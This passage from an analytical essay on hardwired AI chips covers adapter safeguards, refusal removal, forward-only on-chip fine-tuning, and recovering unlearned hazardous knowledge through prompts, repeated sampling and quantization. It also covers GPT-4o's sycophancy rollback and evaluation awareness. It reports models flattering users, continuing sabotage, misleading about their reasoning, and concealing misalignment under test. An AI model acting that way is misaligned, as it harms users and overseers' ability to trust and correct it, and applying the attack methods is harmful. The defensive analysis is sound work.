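A developer can use the same memory to correct a model. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) did something close to this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of the HC1's model. They trained a rank-16 adapter for 150 steps to scramble the model's internal state when it began to produce harmful content, but not on ordinary requests. Harmful answers fell by about 90 percent across a range of attacks that they had not used in training, with little loss of general ability. So a developer can add a substantial safeguard with an adapter that would fit on the HC1, and training it takes about as much compute as a typical attack.

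However, a safeguard added this way is less reliable than an attack. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to spread harmful requests over several messages. The testers often got past this defense and others like it, in some cases more than 70 percent of the time. Adding a safeguard is harder than removing one because the developer has to anticipate requests that nobody has written yet, while an attacker needs only a model that usually complies.

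Arditi and colleagues' experiments point to another reason why removing refusals is easier than restoring them. Subtracting the refusal pattern makes a model comply with harmful requests, but adding the pattern makes it refuse harmless ones as well, which ruins the product. A useful repair must therefore teach the model which requests to refuse, and that takes better training data and more testing than removing refusals does.

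Problems with a model's manner, such as flattery or overlong answers, are easier to fix because the developer wants a general shift in behavior and no adversary is looking for inputs where the fix fails. Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab's results on small datasets suggest that an adapter would correct these problems about as well as retraining the whole model.

A repair made with an adapter is easier to remove on a hardwired chip than on a GPU. On a GPU, a developer can add BA to W once and distribute only the sum, so owners would have to do some work to undo the repair. On a hardwired chip, W can't change, so the repair remains a separate file that the host must load. An owner who prefers the old behavior can leave that file out or load a different adapter, unless the chip runs only with an adapter that the developer has signed.

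### Training the adapter on another machine

The easiest way to make an adapter for the HC1 is to train it on a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 8B and load the finished file onto the chip. This training doesn't use the chip, so the chip's circuitry doesn't make it harder.

The HC1's weights are rounded versions of the downloaded ones, so an adapter trained on the 16-bit model would be applied to slightly different weights and might work less well. The attacker could avoid this by rounding the downloaded weights in the same way before training. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) showed in *QLoRA* that adapters can be trained on top of fixed 4-bit weights with little or no loss in performance, and they fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single GPU. Taalas uses its own 3-bit format, so an outsider might have to guess at some details. The standard format planned for the HC2 would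 remove that obstacle.

If the developer has kept the weights secret, this route is unavailable unless someone steals them or reads them out of the metal. A company's private version of an open model is a partial exception. Light fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so an adapter made for the public model might still work on the private one.

### Training the adapter on the chip itself

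Fine-tuning normally uses a forward pass, in which the model processes some text, and then a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass multiplies by the same weight tables in the opposite direction and needs the intermediate results from the forward pass. A chip built for inference doesn't do this reverse multiplication or save those results. Some training methods need only the forward pass, so this doesn't rule out training on the HC1.

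Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, MeZO, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Applied to an adapter, it works as follows. Let θ be all the adapter's numbers in one long list. A program draws a random list z of the same length and runs the same examples through the model twice, once with θ + εz and once with θ − εz, where ε is a small number such as 0.001. It measures the model's error L each time and computes

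g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε.

If g is positive, moving along z makes the model worse, so the program subtracts a small multiple of gz from θ. Then it draws a new z. Because each step uses a random direction and corrects it with only one measurement, the method needs many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning. Still, on a model with 13 billion weights, it came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on seven of eleven language tasks. Malladi and colleagues got it to work with adapters as well as with full models.

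On an HC1, the host would do the bookkeeping and the chip would do the forward passes. Malladi and colleagues used 20,000 steps for their larger models. Suppose that each step uses 16 examples of 256 tokens and that the chip reads them twice, for a total of 8,192 tokens. The whole run then takes 164 million tokens, and

20,000 × 8,192 / 17,000 ≈ 9,640 seconds,

or about 2.7 hours. At 200 watts, the card would use roughly half a kilowatt-hour. At the cost that The Kaitchup reports, three-quarters of a cent per million tokens, the run would come to $1.23.

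This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The chip reads training text at least as fast as it writes answers. This is likely, because it knows the whole text in advance and doesn't have to finish one token before starting the next.
- The host can load a new adapter before every pass, 40,000 times in all. At 84 megabytes each, over a connection that carries four gigabytes per second, this adds about 14 minutes. Generating 42 million random numbers for each step could take a slow host longer than that, though a lower rank would help.
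- The chip stores adapters precisely enough that changes as small as εz don't disappear in rounding.
- The host can see output probabilities. To measure the error, it must know what probability the model gave to each correct next token, which a service that returns only finished text does not reveal.
- The task takes no more than 20,000 steps. Malladi and colleagues tested classification and question answering, not the removal of refusals. Since ordinary fine-tuning can remove refusals with ten examples, this seems an easy target, and even a tenfold error would mean only 27 hours.

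An attacker can use evolution strategies, which don't require output probabilities. This older method tries many random variations of a model, scores each one's output, and moves the weights toward the variations that scored highest. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 variations per step. On a number puzzle, it beat two standard forms of reinforcement learning. Any program that reads the answers can provide the score, so an attacker could have a second model judge how fully each answer complied with a harmful request.

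The chip must generate full answers for this, which takes longer. With 30 variations, 100 requests for each and 200 tokens per answer, each step would require 600,000 tokens, or 35 seconds on an HC1. Three hundred steps would take just under three hours, but nobody knows how many steps the job would need.

A newer version of the method suits adapter hardware especially well. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues build each variation as a product of two thin tables, so running it takes little more computation than running the original model. The HC1's adapter circuits do exactly this calculation. On a GPU, Sarkar and colleagues add the successful variations to the full weights, where they can add up to a change of high rank. The HC1's owner would have to compress that change into an adapter of fixed rank.

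On-chip training helps an attacker only when the weights are secret, because an attacker who could download them would train faster on a GPU. MeZO and evolution strategies don't require access to W, only the ability to load adapters and observe the outputs. An open-adapter chip therefore lets its owner fine-tune a model whose weights the owner has never seen, and the HC1's speed makes this practical.

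The developer could prevent this by having the chip check each adapter for a signature, since each of the 40,000 trial versions would need its own. Limiting how often the chip accepts a new adapter would also help. At one per day, the MeZO run would take over a century, while a developer who issues a few corrections a year would hardly be affected. An attacker with hundreds of chips could divide up the variations in an evolution strategy, and the limit would do nothing against an adapter trained elsewhere. It would still be a simple precaution for a secret model in a consumer device.

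### Why the chip can't train a new model

An HC1 still cannot train a new large model. However long the training lasts, the output remains Wx plus a correction of limited rank, and W stays the same. To replace one of the model's square tables completely, the correction would have to cancel W and add a new table. This generally takes rank 4,096, and B and A would then contain 33.6 million numbers, twice as many as the table they replace. A chip with that much writable memory could store the tables there directly, without the ROM.

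The chip's circuits also fix the number of layers and the size of each table, so its owner can't use it to run a different model, let alone train one. The owner could use it to generate training text for a model on other hardware, and one HC1 can produce nearly 1.5 billion tokens a day. But training that model would still require processors with writable weights.

### Adding to the computation through the host

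Owners can sometimes imitate an adapter even on a chip without adapter memory. Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture has no SRAM, so it relies on the host for attention. In every layer the host sends the chip a list of 4,096 numbers, and an owner who alters these lists can reproduce much of an adapter's effect.

Suppose the host should send x, which the chip will multiply by W. The host sends x + BAx instead, and the chip computes

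W(x + BAx) = Wx + (WB)(Ax).

This is the output of an adapter, with WB in place of B. The chip applies the adapter without storing any extra numbers. In a Llama-type model the chip also adds x to an earlier result and rescales the sum before multiplying, so the match isn't exact, but the host's addition still passes through the fixed weights and changes the answer. The host can make such an addition in all 32 layers. At rank 16, this takes the host about 131,000 multiplications per layer, or 4.2 million per token, which a laptop can do easily.

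An owner could load an adapter this way after training it on a copy of the weights, or train one on Li's chip with MeZO, since the chip also returns a score for every token in the vocabulary. The design's slowness would hinder MeZO training. Li expects 10 to 20 tokens per second on an ordinary laptop, because the host computes attention slowly. At 20 tokens per second, the run that takes 2.7 hours on an HC1 would take 95 days. With a faster processor for attention, it would take ten days at Li's limit of 188 tokens per second.

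If a chip lets the host read the scores and choose the next token, an attacker could also use those scores to steer the model into giving harmful answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this to a large model using two much smaller ones, one safe and one with its safeguards removed. At each token, they compared the small models' probabilities and shifted the large model's probabilities by the difference. The large model then gave harmful answers to more than 99 percent of the test requests, although they had changed none of its weights.

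Taalas runs attention on the chip, which keeps the intermediate results away from the host but requires a key-value cache. The cache is writable memory, and the model multiplies by its contents in every layer. Malladi and colleagues also trained prefixes, sets of artificial keys and values placed before the real conversation, which change a model's behavior much as an adapter does. If the host can load a saved conversation into the cache, for example to avoid processing a long document again, it can also load a trained prefix.

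To keep out all such additions, a chip would have to compute attention internally, fill its own cache, accept only ordinary tokens and return only the tokens it selects. The developer could then correct the model from the host only by changing the input text or screening the output text.

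## Hazardous knowledge: what must be removed before manufacture

If testers discover a year after a hardwired chip goes on sale that its model can explain how to make a virus more dangerous, the developer cannot remove that knowledge, because it is stored in the same fixed tables as everything else the model learned. An adapter, a system prompt or a filter can at most keep the model from revealing it.

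The developer must therefore remove hazardous knowledge before the factory makes the masks. One way is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. The other is unlearning, which means training a finished model further until it loses the knowledge, or at least stops showing it.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could keep knowledge of biological threats out of them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

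The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for keywords that another language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. About 91 percent of documents contain too few of these keywords to need a closer look and go straight into the training data. Second, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and discards those it rates as hazardous. Running the classifier took 0.83 percent of the computation used to train the model. A cruder version skips the classifier and discards everything the keyword search flags, which is 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Both main filtered models used the cruder version for the first 500 billion tokens, and one added the classifier for the last 50 billion.

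O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology. A model can score 46 percent on this set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

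They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, training all the weights in two runs and adapters in two others. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, the scrambling method of Zou and colleagues.

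This kind of resistance is still cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with a suitable set of texts could reverse the filter for less than $100. The essay that put the cost at about $200 may have counted all four runs. Obtaining the texts could be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the public dataset they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise.

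A sealed chip rules out this attack, so a filter should be judged by how much the model knows when its weights become final, not by how many steps the filter survives. On that measure, filtering individual tokens works better than discarding whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They hid medical words and phrases wherever these occurred, even in documents about something else. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. It also scored close to chance on two medical exams, and token filtering's advantage grew with model size.

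Filtering can also leave a model with more ability than its designers intended. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of text and removed every protein that came from a virus. They then compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory measurements. In the largest model, which had three billion weights, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124. Most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. Either the filtered model learned enough from non-viral proteins to make the influenza predictions, or the unfiltered model was already poor at them. In both cases, a developer would be wrong to assume that removing the influenza data had removed the ability.

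Filtering also doesn't suit every hazard. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that it works for whole fields of science and engineering, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost anything. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

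### When the user supplies the information

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use hazardous information from a prompt by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asking each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well only when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other.

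No defense stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract. A sealed chip's model can't be fine-tuned, so filtering and circuit breaking together should protect it better than they protect a downloadable model. The combination is still vulnerable to jailbreaks spread over several messages.

This test also makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a layperson could easily answer them from the abstract. Someone who can find the right paper can usually read it too, so a model that repeats it helps them less. A model that could plan a series of experiments from twenty papers would be more useful to an attacker, but the questions don't measure whether a model without the hazardous knowledge could do that.

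### Why unlearning may last longer in a chip

Unlearning is much cheaper than training a new model on filtered data, and it works on a model that already exists. A company that wanted to put Llama 3.1 8B on a chip without its knowledge of pathogens would have little choice but to use it. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, fine-tunes the model until hazardous text produces a meaningless internal state, while keeping its internal state on other text unchanged.

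Unlearning has held up badly on models that people can fine-tune. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which ten examples unrelated to the hazard restored most of what RMU had suppressed. According to the survey, the experimenters concluded that unlearning, like safety training, mainly obscures knowledge instead of removing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which fine-tuning restored more than 88 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

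Nearly all of this evidence comes from changing the weights after unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi's experiments on medical knowledge show how much the methods differ before anyone changes the weights. The table gives their results for models with about a billion weights. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at recognizing correct answers, and the last column shows how much medical text an attacker needed to restore the model's ability to predict such text.

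| Method | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million tokens |

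RMU is the strongest of the four methods in the first column but almost worthless in the last, since an attacker needs little more text against it than against filtering alone. The last column is irrelevant for a sealed chip, so the developer would choose between Glarou and Jaggi's method and RMU mainly by what else each one damages. RMU did about twice as much harm to biology, a subject Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

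Fixed weights can therefore turn a shallow form of unlearning into a lasting one, provided that the chip is sealed. On an open-adapter chip such as the HC1, an attacker can put the relearned knowledge in an adapter, so RMU offers little protection. Filtering would be safer there, because it withstood both adapters and full fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks. A chip like Li's, which passes its intermediate results through the host, falls between the sealed and open-adapter cases. When O'Brien and colleagues altered such results directly, they recovered a surprising amount of knowledge from filtered models on multiple-choice questions, though not in the harder format.

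### Recovering knowledge by prompting alone

Shallow unlearning is useful on a sealed chip only if users can't undo it through the prompt. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts could undo eight unlearning methods, using questions on hazardous biology. They reworded the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, replaced technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

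Seven of the eight methods held up, but ELM did not. It had cut a model's accuracy from 66.5 percent to about 30 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. When Jang and colleagues put filler text in Hindi before each question, accuracy rose to 57.3 percent. They also trained small classifiers to read the answers from the model's internal state. With the Hindi text, the classifiers found the answers in the ELM model, which shows that the knowledge had not been removed, but found nothing useful in the RMU model. Four of the seven methods that held up, including TAR, had also made the model worse at general questions, so part of their apparent success may come from damage to the model.

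Another approach is to ask the same question many times. A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so an answer that unlearning has made unlikely may still turn up. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with questions about invented authors. After NPO, a method that trains a model to treat the forbidden answers as bad ones, a single attempt revealed the forgotten fact 21 percent of the time, and at least one of 128 attempts did so 75 percent of the time.

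In the paper's own comparison, a model that had never seen the facts also went from 17 percent to 62 percent, so most of the apparent leak came from lucky guesses. The hazardous-biology test is harder to interpret. The RMU model answered more questions correctly as the number of attempts grew, but there was no model trained without the material to compare it with. An attacker would also have to recognize the correct answer among 128 attempts, which is difficult without already knowing the subject.

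At 17,000 tokens per second, an HC1 could write 128 answers of 200 tokens each in about a second and a half, so the number of attempts is no obstacle on a hardwired chip. Sampling settings matter more. Reisizadeh and colleagues found almost no leakage from RMU when sampling was limited to the most likely tokens. A chip that did its own sampling could have such a limit built in, though its writing would be less varied. If the host does the sampling, as in Li's design, the owner can remove the limit. Training against repeated questioning is a better remedy. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled many answers during unlearning, picked out the ones that leaked, and trained the model to avoid those too. This cut leakage about the invented authors to 4 percent after 128 attempts.

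Attackers can also use targeted prompts to recover unlearned knowledge. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of unlearning's effect to the model focusing less on certain key words in the question. Repeating those words at the end of the prompt recovered about twice as much forgotten knowledge as random sampling did.

So prompting recovers much less than fine-tuning does, at least with the better methods. But these were simple attacks by researchers with limited time. People will be able to study a chip on sale for as long as it works, and a prompt that recovers the knowledge from one copy will work on every other copy with the same weights.

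### When rounding restores what a model had unlearned

Chip designers usually store weights with few bits to save space, and this quantization can reverse unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested several unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With methods designed to preserve general ability, the models retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After rounding the weights to 4 bits, they retained 83 percent. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

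The cause is the size of the rounding step. In a simple scheme with N bits, each weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

and max|w| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If that is 200, then the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6. Unlearning methods change the weights very little, so as not to damage the rest of the model. As *QUAIL* (2026) explains, a weight that moves by less than half a step will often round to the same value as before. If the original weights are spread evenly between steps, a change of a tenth of a step alters only about one rounded weight in ten. The rounded model is then almost the same as a rounded copy of the original, with its knowledge intact.

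The HC1 stores some weights in only 3 bits each, which doubles the step size again in this scheme. Taalas's format may behave differently, but a developer could not assume that unlearning would survive it.

Later work has found the same problem and ways around it. In *DurableUn* (2026), 4-bit rounding brought back the forgotten material with every method that had really suppressed it, while 8-bit rounding did not. The method that suppressed the material most thoroughly was also the most fragile, and correct answers about that material rose nearly nineteenfold after 4-bit rounding. Accuracy on everything else hardly changed, so an ordinary quality check after rounding would not have revealed the problem.

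The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues limited these changes to the parts of the model most involved in the material to be forgotten. With one method, 4-bit rounding had raised the score for reciting the books from 3 to 66 out of 100, but with the larger changes the score stayed at zero. The results depended heavily on the settings, however, and in another case the model could no longer answer a set of factual questions. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) concentrates the changes in an adapter and then rounds the combined weights. This helped in many cases, though the benefit varied by dataset.

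Two other methods from 2026 look better still. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge stayed unlearned after rounding to 8 bits and to 4 bits, though the model lost some general usefulness at 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits brought back some memorized material, but the model still showed less of it than one trained without the text. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for a set of weights where nearby values also leave the material unlearned, so that the small changes from rounding do not bring it back. Rounding therefore need not restore removed knowledge, but whether it does depends on the method, the data and the number of bits.

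Filtering the training data largely avoids the problem, because there is no earlier version of the model for rounding to restore. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained without the news articles scored 33 on questions about them before 4-bit rounding and 36 after it, while one of the unlearned models rose from 29 to 50.

A hardwired chip makes the rounded weights permanent, so the developer has to test them before manufacture, even if the 16-bit model has already passed. The test is easy to run on a GPU and should use the chip's exact number format. It should include repeated sampling and questions in several languages, since unlearning can fail under either. For an open-adapter chip, it should also include fine-tuning. If the developer used an adapter to make the unlearning changes, they need to merge it into the weights before rounding so that the chip's owner can't leave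 it out.

### Knowledge that becomes hazardous later

A filter can remove only what its designers already consider dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs from papers on known threats, so it would let through a harmless-looking paper whose importance nobody had yet noticed. Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory finds that a common technique makes an obscure virus spread easily between people. A chip made in 2027 would not contain the discovery, but it might contain detailed knowledge of both the technique and the virus. A user could then paste a report of the discovery into the prompt and ask how to proceed.

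Such cases are more common in software. A model may have learned the code of a widely used program years before anyone found a serious flaw in it. Once the flaw is public, that knowledge helps people exploit the flaw as well as repair it. No developer could have filtered out all popular software in advance.

A model may also gain dangerous knowledge by combining harmless pieces of information. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated. They consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. If they can, even a perfect filter for known topics might miss some hazards, and the developer might learn of them only after the chip was on sale.

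As a precaution, developers could filter more broadly than current threats require. O'Brien and colleagues' crude filter removed nearly a tenth of the documents without a measurable loss in other subjects, so there may be room to cut more. But filtering broadly around virology would remove much of what doctors and vaccine researchers need, and nobody can design a filter for a field that doesn't exist yet.

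A developer could instead keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and store it in documents that the model consults. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models that companies run themselves, with access to the documents limited to trusted users. The approach suits hardwired chips particularly well because the operator can withdraw a document as soon as it proves dangerous, without changing the weights. This works in a data center, but the owner of a device could keep an old copy of the withdrawn document or supply another one.

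## Misbehavior found after release: the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI first rewrote the system prompt and then replaced the weights. If the model had been hardwired into chips, OpenAI could still have rewritten the prompt but could not have replaced the weights.

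### What OpenAI changed, and when

By its own count, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes these updates by fine-tuning a model on examples of ideal responses, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals that score answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the model's behavior.

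For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

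The new version complimented users, but it also fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), it supported delusions as well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version's weights, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted about five days, from the first affected users to the last.

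### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update with automated questions, safety checks, conversations with in-house experts and a trial on a small number of users. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test measured sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the experts reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the trial users liked it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision.

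The trial and the training failed for much the same reason, which is that both depended on whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same wrong result with more statistical confidence.

### The same fault on hardwired chips

Suppose that OpenAI had run GPT-4o on a set of hardwired chips and that the flattering version was in the circuitry.

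| OpenAI's repair | Sealed chips in OpenAI's data center | Sealed chips in customers' devices |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt, April 27 | Works the same night | Works once each device installs it |
| Previous weights, April 28–29 | Possible only while the previous chips are still available | Requires a replacement chip |
| Changes to later training | Take effect in the next chip | Take effect in the next chip |

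A GPU can run either version of a model, so OpenAI could return to the old one without changing its hardware. With hardwired chips, it would have needed enough of the old chips to serve everybody, and it could not have gone back once they were gone. A company that replaced its chips gradually would still have the old ones for a while, and it might notice the fault early in the process. If the new chips had served one percent of ChatGPT's users, that would still have been five million people a week, probably enough for complaints to reach the company.

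If the model were hardwired into customers' devices, some owners would refuse the new system prompt. Sycophancy gives people an unusual reason to refuse, because they may enjoy the constant agreement. The trial users had liked the flattering version.

The new prompt also wasn't enough for OpenAI, which started replacing the weights the next day. OpenAI's two accounts give no measurements of how much flattery remained between the prompt change and the replacement of the weights. On a sealed chip, any flattery that remained after a prompt change would last until the owner replaced the chip.

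OpenAI needed a day to restore GPT-4o's old weights, whereas Taalas needs about two months to put new weights on a chip. OpenAI also had a good earlier version to return to. If the fault had been there from the first release, the company would have had to train a better model before the two months could begin. The new chips would then have to reach owners. If owners replaced their devices at a steady rate over two years, the average owner would wait 14 months in total, about 85 times as long as the GPT-4o fault lasted. The cost of making the new chips might add to the delay.

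Adapters would shorten the wait for a fix. On a chip like the HC1, OpenAI could have delivered most of the April update as an adapter and withdrawn it by loading the previous one. But the same adapter memory would also have allowed the faulty update onto the chip. A sealed chip holding the earlier GPT-4o could not have received the update, so its users would never have been exposed to it.

### The case for leaving a model alone

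People who relied on ChatGPT for personal advice effectively had a different adviser from one day to the next. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes gave too little information. On a sealed chip, nobody can make such a change to the weights, including a well-meaning developer or an intruder who has taken over the developer's update system.

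This protection is strongest for someone who has the chip. The operator of a remote service can still rewrite the system prompt or send requests to different chips, and users may not notice. A hospital can also keep a model the same without hardwiring it, by downloading an open-weight model, running it on its own GPUs and never updating it. It then keeps the option of repairing the model later. The chip has an advantage only for people who worry that someone will misuse that option.

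Fixed weights also keep test results valid for longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more often misleading about its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to do either. Results for one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same developer.

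At GPT-4o's rate of five major updates a year, outside testers have about ten weeks to study each version. If a chip with a hardwired model stayed on sale for three years, testers could keep adding to one set of results, and users could learn which questions the model handles badly. Attackers would also have those three years to study the model.

### How much better the tests would have to be

How many more faults a chip maker needs to find before manufacture depends on how long each one would otherwise last.

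Suppose that one release in five has a serious fault in behavior, which is roughly GPT-4o's known record. A service with writable weights that makes five updates a year has 16 releases in three years, counting the first. On average, about 3.2 of them are faulty. If each fault lasts five days, users get

3.2 × 5 = 16 days

of bad behavior. A sealed chip has only one release, but if that one is faulty, the fault lasts for all 1,095 days. The average is

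0.2 × 1,095 = 219 days.

For the chip to do as well as the service, its chance of a serious fault would have to fall from 20 percent to about 1.5 percent. If a new system prompt could remove three-quarters of the harm after five days, about 6 percent would be low enough. These figures treat all faults as equally bad and assume that the service finds every one quickly. In this example, avoiding updates doesn't make up for being unable to repair faults, because the chip has far fewer faults than the service but behaves badly for much longer.

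Reducing the risk to 1.5 percent may be possible for faults like GPT-4o's. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let behavior problems block a release, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. Those changes would probably have stopped the April update. A manufacturer with two months of production at stake would have even more reason to listen to experts who thought something was off.

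Some faults are too rare to find in testing before release. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, testers need about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be about 500 such cases every week. OpenAI concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps reveal the rest.

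A long public trial before manufacture is therefore the best substitute for later repair. A company could offer the model on GPUs, with the same rounded weights it plans to put in the chip, and order the masks only after several months of ordinary use. OpenAI's proposed "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early, would be a small version of this. Llama 3.1 8B had been public for about 19 months when Taalas unveiled the HC1, although not with the HC1's rounding. The drawback is that the chip would carry an older model, which is reportedly also what put Google off hardwired Gemini chips.

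### Misalignment that tests may not reveal

Anyone who looked for GPT-4o's flattery could find it, but a model with concealed misalignment behaves well when it appears to be under test, despite having harmful tendencies that its developers did not intend. A model might do this to improve its chances of deployment, or to avoid further training that would change its abilities or values (*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). If such a model passed the last test before manufacture, nobody could retrain the copies in the chips.

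Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that people are losing some of their means of overseeing AI systems. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a misaligned model behaved well in all of those runs, only the other 4 percent could expose it.

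That is the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave no differently. Anthropic has looked for signs that the suspicion affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how investigators examined the model's internal state during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. This matters because a model can look safer than it is by being more careful in tests, or more dangerous than it is by playing along with an obvious fiction.

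Outside reviewers have had similar doubts for most of 2026. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that the testing company Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found the model so aware of being tested that the company did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. METR's main concern about the alignment tests was evaluation awareness.

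METR returned to the subject in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Anthropic shares part of the reviewers' concern about its methods, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

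Weak tests are a particular problem for a chip. Suppose experts give a model a 1 percent chance of concealed misalignment before testing. If the tests would expose nine out of ten misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.1 percent. If they would expose only one in ten, a pass lowers it to 0.9 percent. Repeating the tests helps little if the model recognizes all of them for the same reason. A long public trial is better because real use doesn't look like a test, but a model might misbehave only in situations that don't arise during the trial.

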